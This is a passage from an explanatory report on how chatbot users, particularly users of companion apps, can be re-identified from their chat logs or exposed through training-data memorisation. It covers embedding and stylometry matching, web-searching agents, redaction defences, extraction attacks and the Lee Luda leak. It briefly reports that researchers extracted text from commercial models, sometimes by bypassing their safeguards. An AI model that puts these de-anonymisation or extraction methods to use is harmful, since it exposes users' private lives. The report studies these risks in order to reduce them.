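Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so two of the personas hid their authors well. The personas may not be the only reason, because all three comparisons were between a blog and tweets, and the researchers had only 2,500 words of Schafer's own writing.

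Studies of fiction separate the effects a little better. Skorinkin and Orekhov (2023), in *Hacking stylometry with multiple voices*, found that imaginary writers with voices of their own can override the real author's signal in Burrows's Delta. Kovalev (2025) applied Delta to a single novel, Mario Vargas Llosa's *The Storyteller*, and it grouped the chapters by the book's two narrative voices.

Delta also had trouble identifying J.K. Rowling as the author of the crime novels she published as Robert Galbraith. *Does Burrows' Delta really confirm that Rowling and Galbraith are the same author?* (2024) found that Delta pointed to Rowling when the other candidate authors wrote fantasy, but was inconclusive when they wrote detective novels.

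These are professional writers, who revise their work and try to sound like someone else. A person improvising with a chatbot probably keeps more of their own punctuation and misspellings. Fan fiction is closer to what ordinary users write, since its writers are amateurs and often use characters they didn't create. When trained on other fan fiction, LUAR put the right writer in its top eight for about half of the 16,456 authors in that test. But it compared stories with other stories, and an author's stories may have shared characters or a setting. Matching a story to the same person's posts about multiple sclerosis would be harder.

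Invented facts could reduce the accuracy of Lermen and colleagues' method more than that of the Netflix score, to which a false fact adds nothing. If the nurse plays a divorced pilot, the model may list "pilot" and "divorced" among the facts about her. The embedding of that list then moves closer to those of real pilots, and her forum account may never reach the shortlist.

A fictional character can also link two accounts. Suppose someone plays the same smuggler, with the same ship and the same drowned brother, on Character.AI and on a public role-play forum. Few other people would play a character with those details, so an attacker could link the accounts without learning anything true about the user. The forum account might then lead to a name.

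Role-play does not protect the rest of a log either. If the user talks about real life elsewhere in the log, an attacker could ignore the role-play and work from those conversations.

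## What tests on real chatbot conversations show

Few researchers have tried to identify people from ordinary chatbot conversations. These are often short, and many contain requests that thousands of other people also make. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, PromptAnonBench, in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*

### Matching anonymous chats to known users

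Pham and colleagues studied services that remove the IP address and account details from a customer's messages before passing them on to a company such as OpenAI. The company can still read the text, so if the customer once had an ordinary account there, it could compare the anonymous chats with the old ones. A companion app could do the same to someone who closes an account and returns under a new name.

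The researchers used two public collections and kept only what the users had typed.

| | WildChat | SWE-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Source | People using OpenAI's models, 2024–25 | Programmers using AI coding agents, 2026 |
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Average conversations per user | 7 | 27 |
| Median words per conversation | 45 | 58 |

The blog posts in the 2012 stylometry study had a median length of 335 words. The makers of both chat collections had already filtered out the personal identifiers they detected, and Pham and colleagues also removed file paths, web addresses and usernames from SWE-Chat. Their version of WildChat leaves out toxic conversations, so it probably lacks much of the sexual material that companion logs contain.

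A "user" in this test is not always one person. In SWE-Chat, it is an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, or a project if no account name was available and the project had only one user. In WildChat, it is a combination of a scrambled IP address, a browser and device description, and a language setting. Someone who buys a new phone therefore counts as a second user. Pham and colleagues argue that splitting a person this way can only lower the success rate, because the program gets no credit for matching the person's earlier chats to the later ones. But two people who share an office connection and use the same browser and language would count as one user, and the program would get credit for matching one person's chats to the other's.

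The researchers sorted the conversations by date, then treated the latest quarter as anonymous and the earlier ones as records whose authors the attacker already knew. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 model turned each conversation into 3,072 numbers. In the simplest version of the attack, the program found the known conversation closest to each anonymous one and named its author, or named no one if the match was too weak. Among more than 40,000 candidates, it linked two conversations that one WildChat user had five months apart.

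Pham and colleagues report two rates. The first is the share of known users (those with earlier conversations on record) for whom the program correctly matched at least one conversation. The second is the share of unknown users for whom it matched at least one conversation to somebody, which is always a mistake. Accepting weaker matches raises both rates.

When the program falsely matched 10 per cent of unknown users, it found 50 to 75 per cent of the known SWE-Chat users and up to about 10 per cent of the known WildChat users. Random guessing found at most 5 per cent of the known users in SWE-Chat and 1 per cent in WildChat. The SWE-Chat test had only about 30 known users, so the program found about 15 to 23 people. The WildChat test had roughly 500 to 1,500 known users, depending on which earlier records the attacker held.

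Programmers were probably easier to find because they keep returning to the same project, and embeddings reflect subject matter. They also had more conversations each and far fewer people to be confused with. In both groups, a user counts as found if the program makes one correct match, even if it attributes the rest of that user's conversations to other people. An attacker would not know which match was correct.

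### Why most of the names would be wrong

Suppose an attacker has chats from 10,000 anonymous users and already has identified chats from 1,000 of them. At the WildChat rates, the result would be:

| | Users | Correctly named | Falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the attacker | 1,000 | 100 | Not counted here |
| Unknown to the attacker | 9,000 | 0 | 900 |

At most one name in ten would be right. The true share would be lower, because the program would also match some of the known users to the wrong person. At the SWE-Chat rates, the program would produce 500 to 750 correct names and the same 900 false ones, so 36 to 45 per cent would be right. The 900 false names would disappear only if the attacker knew that every anonymous user was in the identified records.

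Such a match is right about one time in ten, so an employer or a court that treated it as proof would usually accuse the wrong person. It is still valuable as a lead, because randomly pairing one of the 1,000 known names with one of the 10,000 anonymous users would be right only one time in 10,000. One-in-ten odds may be enough for someone who can check ten names by other means.

Pham and colleagues also found more of the WildChat users when they let the program return several candidates instead of one. This found hardly any more SWE-Chat users, because most of the matches the program accepted there were already right. In early trials, having a language model choose from the shortlist did not improve on the other methods. That step made a large difference in Lermen and colleagues' tests on forum accounts, but a 45-word chat may contain too few facts to reason about.

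### Older records and longer chats

When Pham and colleagues varied which earlier conversations the attacker held, the attack identified fewer people as the gap between the known and anonymous chats grew. It still did much better than chance with a gap as long as half the collection. People's interests and style change over time, but some of the decline may have come from a different mix of known and unknown users in each test.

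More records did not reliably help the attacks, because they also added people who might be mistaken for the author. Longer conversations generally helped attacks that used embeddings. On WildChat, when the attacker allowed few false matches, counting four-character sequences, a standard technique in stylometry, sometimes worked as well as embeddings or slightly better. Typing habits can therefore identify people even in short chats.

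### Putting one person's chats back together

An operator might try to protect users by deleting the code that links each person's messages. Pham and colleagues tested how well a program could undo this by grouping anonymous conversations by author.

Suppose the nurse in Port Ellery has ten conversations in the pile, and the program puts six of them in a cluster with four by other people. For each of those six, precision is 0.6, because six of the ten conversations in the cluster are hers. Recall is also 0.6, because the cluster contains six of her ten. The researchers averaged both figures over all the conversations and combined the averages into a single score:

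F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat. Simple strategies, such as putting everything in one cluster, scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Deleting the code gives some protection, but an attacker could still recover part of many people's histories. The clusters would also contain strangers' chats, so someone reading the nurse's cluster might attribute another user's divorce or drinking to her.

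### One research group's ChatGPT logs

Ko and colleagues, who also tested agents on the AOL searches, tried the more ambitious task of finding a name on the web. They started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from at most 12 users in their own research group. They used GPT-5 to select 30 conversations relevant to privacy, excluding those that were mostly debugging or grammar correction. They then masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to a Gemini agent that could search the web.

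Ko and colleagues confirmed one identification. The agent combined an institution, a rough location, a research topic and a role with clues about publications, then compared events in the chats with public career histories. For most of the other conversations, it narrowed the search only to a broad group.

The agent could search beyond the 12 people, so naming one of them was much harder than a one-in-12 guess. But the researchers had no record of who wrote which session, so they could confirm only that the person belonged to the group, not that this person wrote the chats. Colleagues share an institution and often a topic, so the agent could have named the wrong member. The result also doesn't give a reliable success rate. It is one in 30 if counted by conversation but at least one in 12 if counted by person, and the researchers say their case studies can't establish how often such identifications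 occur.

### Traits that a model can still infer

A company can learn about a user without finding their name. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The participants had also stated their age, gender and country in a survey. The researchers used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to remove messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked the same model to guess three traits from the remaining messages.

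The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Classifier using text features | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the model settled on the right country or gender, it had typically done so within the first 5 per cent of a person's messages, the smallest share tested. The scrubbing was limited, however. Zaman and Garimella ran software that detects names and places, but their description of the method indicates that they used it only to count disclosures, so messages that mentioned a local bank or a city could have stayed in. Brazilians also revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. The score for country shows that removing explicit statements is not enough to hide it, but it does not show how much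 a model could still infer after thorough redaction.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they asked technical questions. It placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and put nobody aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. An attacker who used these guesses to narrow a search would often rule out the right person.

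Three correct guesses still leave millions of candidates, so they are more useful to an advertiser who can already reach the account than to someone trying to identify the user. Chats about health reveal more sensitive traits. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that a single exchange exposed an average of 33 per cent of a user's personal profile on a strict measure and 41 per cent on a looser one. All but one of the conversations revealed at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health. These figures don't measure how many users could be identified.

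### What redaction and rewriting achieve

#### Against matching

Pham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising a chat from the attacker. One, StyleRemix, rewrites text in a different style, which in this test was formal and in the active voice. The other, a scrubber from the OpenAnonymity service, uses a language model to replace names, organisations, places and project titles with placeholders and to remove emoji, catchphrases and unusual capitalisation.

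Neither scrubbing nor formal paraphrasing made much difference to how many users the program found. The scrubber had less to remove than it would in raw chats, because the collections had already been filtered. But the test also shows that a whole history is hard to disguise, because the attacker needs only one recognisable conversation, and rephrasing a question about kidney dialysis in formal language doesn't hide its topic.

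The researchers also tried adding a message designed to make the embedding model represent the conversation as being about something else. This disrupted clustering more than the other defences did, but didn't meaningfully change how many users the program found. An attacker who knew about the trick could look for the extra message.

Heavier rewriting made much of the text unusable but did not stop the attack. DP-MLM replaces words at random, within limits set by differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much the output can reveal about the input. On SWE-Chat, a language model rated 53 per cent of the rewritten conversations unusable, the lowest of five grades. The attack program still found about 40 to 50 per cent of the known users.

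#### Against web search

Rewriting has done better against agents that search the web, because it can remove the facts they search for. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a system built for this purpose. A model with web access first lists the details in a transcript that could lead to its author, beyond eight standard ones such as age, occupation and location. AURA then rewrites the text repeatedly until a model can no longer infer those details or it reaches a set limit.

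AURA compares the result with the original to find which passages had to change. It restores everything else and writes several versions of those passages. It discards versions that are still too specific, then chooses the one that reveals least. If versions tie, it chooses the one that preserves the most meaning.

Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews, chosen because an agent had already traced each one to a person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Three models then tried to identify the interviewees from the rewritten text. To measure how useful that text remained, the researchers created 4,758 pairs, each matching a fact about an interviewee with a fact about what that person had said. A language model checked how many pairs a reader could still recover.

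| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Paired facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard redaction software | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier method, repeated rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard details only | 3 to 14 | 72.7% to 74.7% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each transcript | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
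| DP-MLM, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

The ranges cover the three attacking models and, for AURA, different rewriting models. Choosing the details separately for each transcript improved privacy with almost no loss of usefulness. The detailed instructions for a single rewrite protected people less than the brief ones, perhaps because they also specified what to preserve.

AURA lost about a quarter of the paired facts, but most of those were about who the person was. When the details were chosen for each transcript, at least 96 per cent of the facts about what people had said survived. That could suit the developer of a companion chatbot reasonably well, because a model can learn how to comfort a young widow from a conversation that no longer mentions the renal ward. It would learn less if the conversation had been changed so that her husband was a friend and his death was a falling-out.

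Wen and Li found a similar trade-off in AgentDoxx. When they paraphrased the passages their trained model had marked, the agents' average success was 48.4 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent after removal. False details stopped every agent in only 44 of the 143 interviews.

These tests do not show how well AURA would resist somebody who already has other chats by the same person. Li and colleagues tested it only against web search, and Pham and colleagues did not include it among their defences. AURA also has no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger model may find clues that these three models missed.

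Re-identification by people who know the author is harder to test. *Anonpsy* (2026) comes closest, using rewritten accounts of psychiatric cases. Raters scored the risk of re-identification from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly link the account to a particular patient. Scores averaged 2.80 for plain rewriting by a language model and 1.54 for the study's own method. The scores reflect the raters' opinions of the risk, and nobody tried to identify the patients.

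### The missing test on companion chats

No published study appears to have tried to re-identify people from companion chats. Researchers working with similar material have been cautious about releasing it. In *CompanionBench*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) used tens of thousands of real conversations to build a test of AI companions. They removed personal identifiers and minors' records, and plan to release only 500 user profiles in Chinese and English, which a language model rewrote and people reviewed.

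*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses chats from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm. Some of the chats included romantic exchanges with the chatbot. Software replaced the identifiers it detected, then eight team members read the selected excerpts and removed what it had missed. The team published excerpts of up to 20 messages but withheld the longer versions because they did not think they could reliably de-identify them. They did not measure the risk of re-identification.

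The clearest reason to expect companion users to be easier to re-identify than WildChat users is that their logs are longer. The Character.AI users who donated their histories had nearly 2,000 messages each on average, while the average WildChat user had seven conversations, each typically a few dozen words long. A companion log also keeps one person's messages together, so an attacker doesn't have to group them by author first.

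Companion users also tend to confide more over time, as Azam and colleagues found, though deep disclosures may be a small part of what they type. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues used to train a simulated user, only 2.28 per cent of turns contained a deep disclosure that followed a good reply from the AI. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 messages would still make about 23 such disclosures, any of which could mention a diagnosis or a death.

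Other differences protect companion users, who write less about their careers and mix fiction into their chats. Their chats may also resemble one another more than programmers' chats do. Thousands of people tell a companion that they are tired or lonely, or say good night to it, and an embedding would place many of those messages close together. The attack in PromptAnonBench also needs identified chats by the same person. A stranger is more likely to have that person's forum posts, and matching chats to a different kind of writing is much less accurate.

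How easily a user can be re-identified therefore depends on who is trying. An operator comparing a new account with its old ones has long logs of the same kind, so it would probably re-identify a larger share of users than the program did in WildChat. A stranger with one log and a search engine would probably do worse than the agents did with scientists' interviews, unless the user's family had posted about events in the log.

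Researchers could test the first case with histories that companion users have donated, if the donors agreed to this use. They could split each history by date, as Pham and colleagues did, and include enough unknown users to measure how many matches are false.

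## How a trained model can repeat a user's messages

Every attack described so far requires the nurse's log. But if an operator trains a model on that log, people who never had a copy may see some of her words, because a model can sometimes reproduce its training text. The risk depends heavily on how often the text, or something very similar, appeared in the training data. A message that appeared only once is usually hard to extract from the model. Companion logs may be riskier than most, because people tell a companion the same stories many times.

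### Memorisation and chatbot memory

A companion that asks the nurse how she is coping with her MS is probably using saved notes, not text the model memorised in training. Many chatbots keep notes about each user in a database. When the nurse writes, the software looks up her notes and adds some of them to the text that the model receives. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes a chatbot with this feature as one "designed to read selected notes".

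The notes can be very personal. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 per cent of them without the user's involvement. About half contained psychological insights about the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes how health details can end up there too. But the software normally uses the nurse's notes only in her own conversations, and the operator can find and delete them like any other record.

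A model memorises text in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that weights store statistical relationships, not records like those in a database. The same weights usually serve every user, so whatever they retain from the nurse's chats could appear in a stranger's conversation. Deleting her notes doesn't change the weights. A note can also become training text if the chatbot uses it in a reply and the operator later trains on that reply.

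### How researchers measure it

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes extraction from regurgitation. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets a model to produce a near-exact copy of training text. Regurgitation is when a model produces such a copy, whatever the user intended. Both are possible only if the model has memorised the text.

Researchers usually test for verbatim extraction by taking 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data, giving the model the first 50, and checking whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Fifty tokens are roughly 35 to 40 words, so a test passage from the nurse's log would have to span several of her short messages and the chatbot's replies.

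Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorisation, because a good model can guess a common phrase. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this with OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose developers published its training data. The study compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 newer ones that the model could not have memorised. With 10-token endings, the model correctly completed 7.5 per cent of the training passages and about 1.8 per cent of the newer ones. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74 per cent and close to zero. If a chatbot told a stranger "Can't sleep, so I downloaded you", that would be weak evidence that it had memorised the nurse's message.

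Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the text but can still learn from the answer. If a company had trained a model only on chats with people who have multiple sclerosis, a match would reveal the nurse's diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to predict their training text a little better than similar text they were not trained on. In the strongest versions, the attacker trains many other models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles.

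The exposure score measures how strongly a model favours a secret that researchers have planted in its training data. Suppose they add an invented six-digit door code to the nurse's log. After training, they rank all 1,000,000 possible codes by how probable the model finds each one in the same sentence:

Exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code)

If the true code ranks first, the exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1) = 19.93 bits. An attacker who tried the codes in the model's order would succeed on the first guess. The exposure falls to 9.97 bits if the true code ranks 1,000th, and to 1 bit if it ranks 500,000th, in the middle of the list.

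With a million candidates, the top-ranked code gets the maximum exposure score of 19.93, however narrowly it beats the next one. The score also doesn't show that the model would write the code in an ordinary reply. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested whether exposure could predict which planted details an attacker would extract. In pairs of one extracted and one unextracted detail, the extracted one had the higher exposure only about 69 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

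Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the exposure score in 2019, in experiments with planted secrets. In 2021 they recovered real training examples from OpenAI's GPT-2. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) summarises later studies. Several, including one by Carlini and colleagues in 2022, found that memorisation depended on model size, how often a text appeared in the training data, and how much of that text the prompt contained. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT by disrupting its usual conversational style.

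### One message in three stages of training

In February the nurse wrote, "I was 31 and choosing my husband's coffin." Developers usually build a chatbot in three stages, and the sentence could enter the training data at any of them.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers commonly go through the collection just once. The nurse's sentence would be in it only if the sentence had become public, for example because a web crawler had copied a chat page opened through a share link. The model would then process the sentence once for each copy in the collection. To get the model to repeat it, someone would probably need to know the words that came before it.

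Later training can hide such text without removing it. *Memorization* (2025) tried to extract books from Llama 3.1 70B and recovered almost nothing from the version trained to follow instructions. After further training on 500 or more samples, that version's output became noticeably closer to the original text for five of the books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) reports that researchers have also extracted parts of New York Times articles by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's service. A failed attempt to extract the nurse's sentence therefore doesn't show that the model no longer contains it.

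Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example conversations. Companion chats are most likely to enter training at this stage, as they did in Meta's pipeline. The dataset is much smaller than the pretraining dataset, and developers often train on it several times. If they make three passes and the nurse has told the coffin story in ten conversations, the model processes it 30 times. Some developers train the model to predict only the chatbot's replies and use her messages as context, but a sympathetic reply may repeat much of what she wrote.

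Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, extracted fine-tuning examples from OLMo 2 13B without knowing how any of them began. They gave the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and it wrote both a user's message and an answer. They compared a million of these outputs with the 939,000 real examples and found that many were nearly identical to a real one. Comparing embeddings found at least ten times as many matches as comparing strings, which missed matches with small changes.

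Most users of commercial chatbots cannot control those markers, so the method doesn't directly apply to them. Barbero and colleagues were also interested in the value of the training data rather than in privacy, and they counted a maths problem as a match even if some of its numbers had changed. A similarly loose match to the nurse's story might expose her only if it kept the coffin and the ward.

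In preference training, the nurse's message is the prompt, and people or a reward model compare replies to it. How much of her message the model retains depends on the method. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google models that complete computer code. Most examples that a model had memorised in fine-tuning remained memorised after preference training. The model rarely memorised data that the researchers had used only to train the reward model. Memorisation was more likely when they skipped the reward model and trained the main model directly on people's preferences.

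Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, can also make it more likely to repeat its training prompts. Barbero and colleagues recovered some training questions word for word from a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on maths. For some questions, the probability that the model would produce them rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, which is still only about once in 100,000 attempts.

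### Extraction from commercial chatbots

Companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests and may filter the output, but these safeguards don't always stop extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced, exactly or almost exactly, in one run.

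| Model | Share of the book | Safeguards bypassed? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Not necessary |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Not necessary |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank them. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent of the text or less.

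Famous books are a poor guide to the risk for private messages, because many copies and quotations of them circulate online and an attacker can easily find their opening lines. The results are more relevant to an operator that relies on filters or the model's refusals to keep its users' messages private. Ahmed and colleagues didn't have to get around any safeguard with two of these models.

### Why a message seen once is hard to extract

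To test the effect of repetition, Noor and colleagues put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning dataset, each between one and 50 times, and trained four small models on it for three passes. They then gave each model the text that came just before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

The models almost never reproduced details that appeared only once in the training data. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16 per cent of details that appeared five times and 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 47 and 88 per cent. The other two models, Gemma 3 1B and VaultGemma 1B, reproduced less than 8 per cent of details that appeared 20 times, but 62 and 46 per cent of those that appeared 50 times. As a check, the researchers gave Gemma 2 the same 50 details at each level of repetition. It reproduced none of them after one appearance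 and 98 per cent after 50.

These experiments made extraction fairly easy. The attacker knew the exact words before each detail, and one of the models' training tasks was to list the personal details in a text. That makes the near-zero result for details that appeared only once more reassuring, at least for models of this size.

An attacker may be unable to extract a text even when a model shows traces of it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test membership inference under conditions favourable to the attacker. With typical training, which passes over the data once, the attack scored below 0.7 on every model from 10 million to a billion parameters, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

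Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that the attack had matched most strongly to one of the models. The attack was correct for 713 of them, while guessing would have been correct for about 500. They could not realistically extract any of the 713, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

The number of attempts follows from the probability, p, that the model produces the text on a single try:

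Chance of seeing it at least once in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a passage on each try, an attacker needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of extracting it. The chance per try is far smaller for some memorised text. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but they could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. Even a probability of 10⁻²¹ was high enough to indicate memorisation, but at that probability an attacker making a thousand tries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95 per cent chance of success.

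### How other people's data affects the risk

Training a model on other people's messages may change what an attacker can extract from it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025), researchers added real email addresses, each appearing only once, to the text they used to train GPT-2 XL. They saved the model at intervals and gave each version the same 25,000 prompts, taken at random from web pages.

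The model didn't produce some addresses soon after training on them, but did later. In some tests, these were up to a third of the memorised addresses. The cause was usually later training text that shared part of the address, such as a first name. When the researchers removed that text and repeated the training, the model no longer produced 167 of 177 such addresses. This partial repetition may explain why addresses that appeared only once came out in these tests but hardly ever did in Noor and colleagues' tests.

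Adding addresses to the training data also made those already in it easier to extract. The researchers trained ten models from the same starting point, each on a larger share of the addresses than the last. With random sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. The addresses in the smallest dataset were up to about 7.5 times as likely to be extracted once the other people's addresses were added.

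Removing data had a similar side effect. When Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted and retrained the model, the same prompts produced different addresses. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before no more came out. The newly exposed addresses had been nearly extractable from the start. If one Replika user withdrew their chats and the company retrained its model, another user's details might therefore become easier to extract.

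These experiments used only email addresses, which often contain common names. The nurse's account of choosing a coffin shares fewer exact phrases with other people's messages, so the effect on it may be smaller. But an operator that finds no leaks in one version of its model can't assume that the next version, trained on new users' chats, is equally safe.

### Why companion logs may be an exception

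The nurse will probably mention her husband's death more than once. She may return to it on his birthday, at her sister's wedding and whenever she can't sleep. Redaction may remove his name each time, but details about the coffin and her age remain. A near-duplicate filter like Meta's could miss the repeated story when the rest of the conversation is new.

A small operator with only a few thousand conversations may add to the repetition by making many passes through them to get the model to adopt the right tone. If the nurse has told the story 15 times and the operator makes ten passes, the model processes some version of it 150 times. Noor and colleagues' models also processed a phone number 150 times if it appeared 50 times in the dataset, and even the least affected model then reproduced 46 per cent of such details.

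That comparison probably overstates the risk to the nurse, because the phone numbers were identical each time, while she would tell her story in different words. The model is more likely to reproduce phrases she repeats, such as a pet name or a line from the funeral, word for word. Ten training passes over the same text may also have a different effect from ten copies of it in a dataset.

Membership inference also becomes easier when a model trains on the same data more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained one model on a full dataset once and another on half of it twice, so both processed the same amount of text. The attack scored 0.62 on the first model and 0.74 on the second. In a separate test, its score rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten.

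A model that has memorised a user's phrases can't necessarily describe the user. *Hubble* (2025) planted chat histories in models' training data and tested whether the models could link each username to a description of the user. The more strongly a model had memorised the chats, the lower the probability it assigned to the description. A model might therefore repeat the nurse's line about the coffin but fail to answer a question about who she is.

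None of these experiments used a model trained on real companion chats. The closest evidence comes from planted details and general collections of conversations. Researchers could plant invented life stories in realistic companion logs, vary the wording and the number of training passes, and measure how often the model repeats each story.

### The Lee Luda case

In January 2021, the South Korean companion chatbot Lee Luda was reported to be revealing details from people's private messages. It had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. A report in the AI Incident Database says the chatbot's developer, Scatter Lab, had used 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. People had submitted the messages to Scatter Lab's other apps,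 including one that gave dating advice based on couples' conversations.

Kim (2021) reported in the Korea Times that Scatter Lab's chatbot had given out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. The company denied that anything identifying had leaked. It said it had removed names and email addresses and deleted all numbers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Irooda Personal Information Leak... Data Must Be Disposed*. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company, which faced criticism for not removing or encoding names, phone numbers and addresses before it developed the chatbot. A Seoul court ruled on a class action against the company in June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the judgment as under appeal.

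The case resembles the nurse's situation, but the messages came from conversations between people, not chats with a companion. Lee Luda also chose its replies from about 100 million stored sentences, so it was mostly copying from a database rather than reproducing text from a model's weights, though that made little difference to the people whose messages it repeated.

### What a repeated passage reveals

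If a model repeats the nurse's April messages to a stranger, the stranger learns about the wedding date, the lighthouse and the pregnancy without access to her log. The stranger could then search for the wedding photographs, much as the AI agents searched for the scientists in Anthropic's interviews.

A passage that the model repeats usually contains far fewer clues than the log. The output has no code that groups the nurse's messages, so a reader who sees the wedding in one reply and the renal ward in another can't tell that both details come from the same person. Longer training examples are riskier because the model might reproduce several clues together.

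A stranger may also be unable to tell whether the passage is real. Companion models routinely write about invented widows and weddings, and a model could combine the nurse's diagnosis with another user's hometown. Someone who took the result as fact might identify the wrong person.

Users may see a passage even if the model rarely repeats it, because a popular service produces far more text than any attacker could request. Suppose a model repeats the nurse's passage in one of every ten million replies. If the service sends 50 million replies a day, about five people will receive the passage daily. Most would take it for fiction, but the operator could not control who received it.

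## Training methods that limit what a model retains

An operator can keep a model from memorising the nurse's chats by never training on them, but then the model learns nothing from them. As a compromise, the operator can remove repeated text, limit how much one person's chats change the weights, or replace real chats with synthetic ones or with statistics.

### What real conversations are worth

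People often correct a chatbot in their next message, and developers can train on those corrections. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) tests this on conversations from WildChat. The trained models scored better on standard tests of alignment and instruction following, without getting worse at other tasks. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method that also uses each person's earlier conversations, and reports clear improvements for individual users. Its researchers expect major gains if a deployed model keeps learning from its users, although their experiments used a fixed set of conversations. Neither study was about companions, but a companion could learn in the same way from a user who objects that a reply about a funeral was too cheerful.

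Developers also study real chats for safety. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which announced a tool for analysing chats in bulk, argues that developers need to know how people use language models, because the models can do so many things. A companion that slowly turned a user against her friends could pass every short test before release. Somebody has to examine real chats to find such a harm, but the operator doesn't have to train on them.

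### Leaving out sensitive chats

Before training, an operator can run a classifier over its conversations and leave out those labelled as sexual, medical or companionship chats. A model can't memorise chats it isn't trained on, and leaving a chat out is easier than removing its effects from a finished model. However, the model can still memorise chats that the classifier misses.

Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of sensitive conversations and the nurse has had 20 of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so at least one will probably enter the training data. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier is more likely to miss a diagnosis mentioned in a request about something else, such as one to shorten a wedding speech. Mireshghallah and colleagues similarly found identifiers in translation tasks.

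The operator could instead exclude every user with even one flagged conversation. The nurse's data would then remain only if the classifier missed all 20, but the operator would lose far more data. A company with a general-purpose assistant might accept that loss. A companion operator would have little data left, since most companion chats involve emotional support. It would have to pay people to write conversations about grief, or accept a companion that handles grief badly.

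### Removing repeated text

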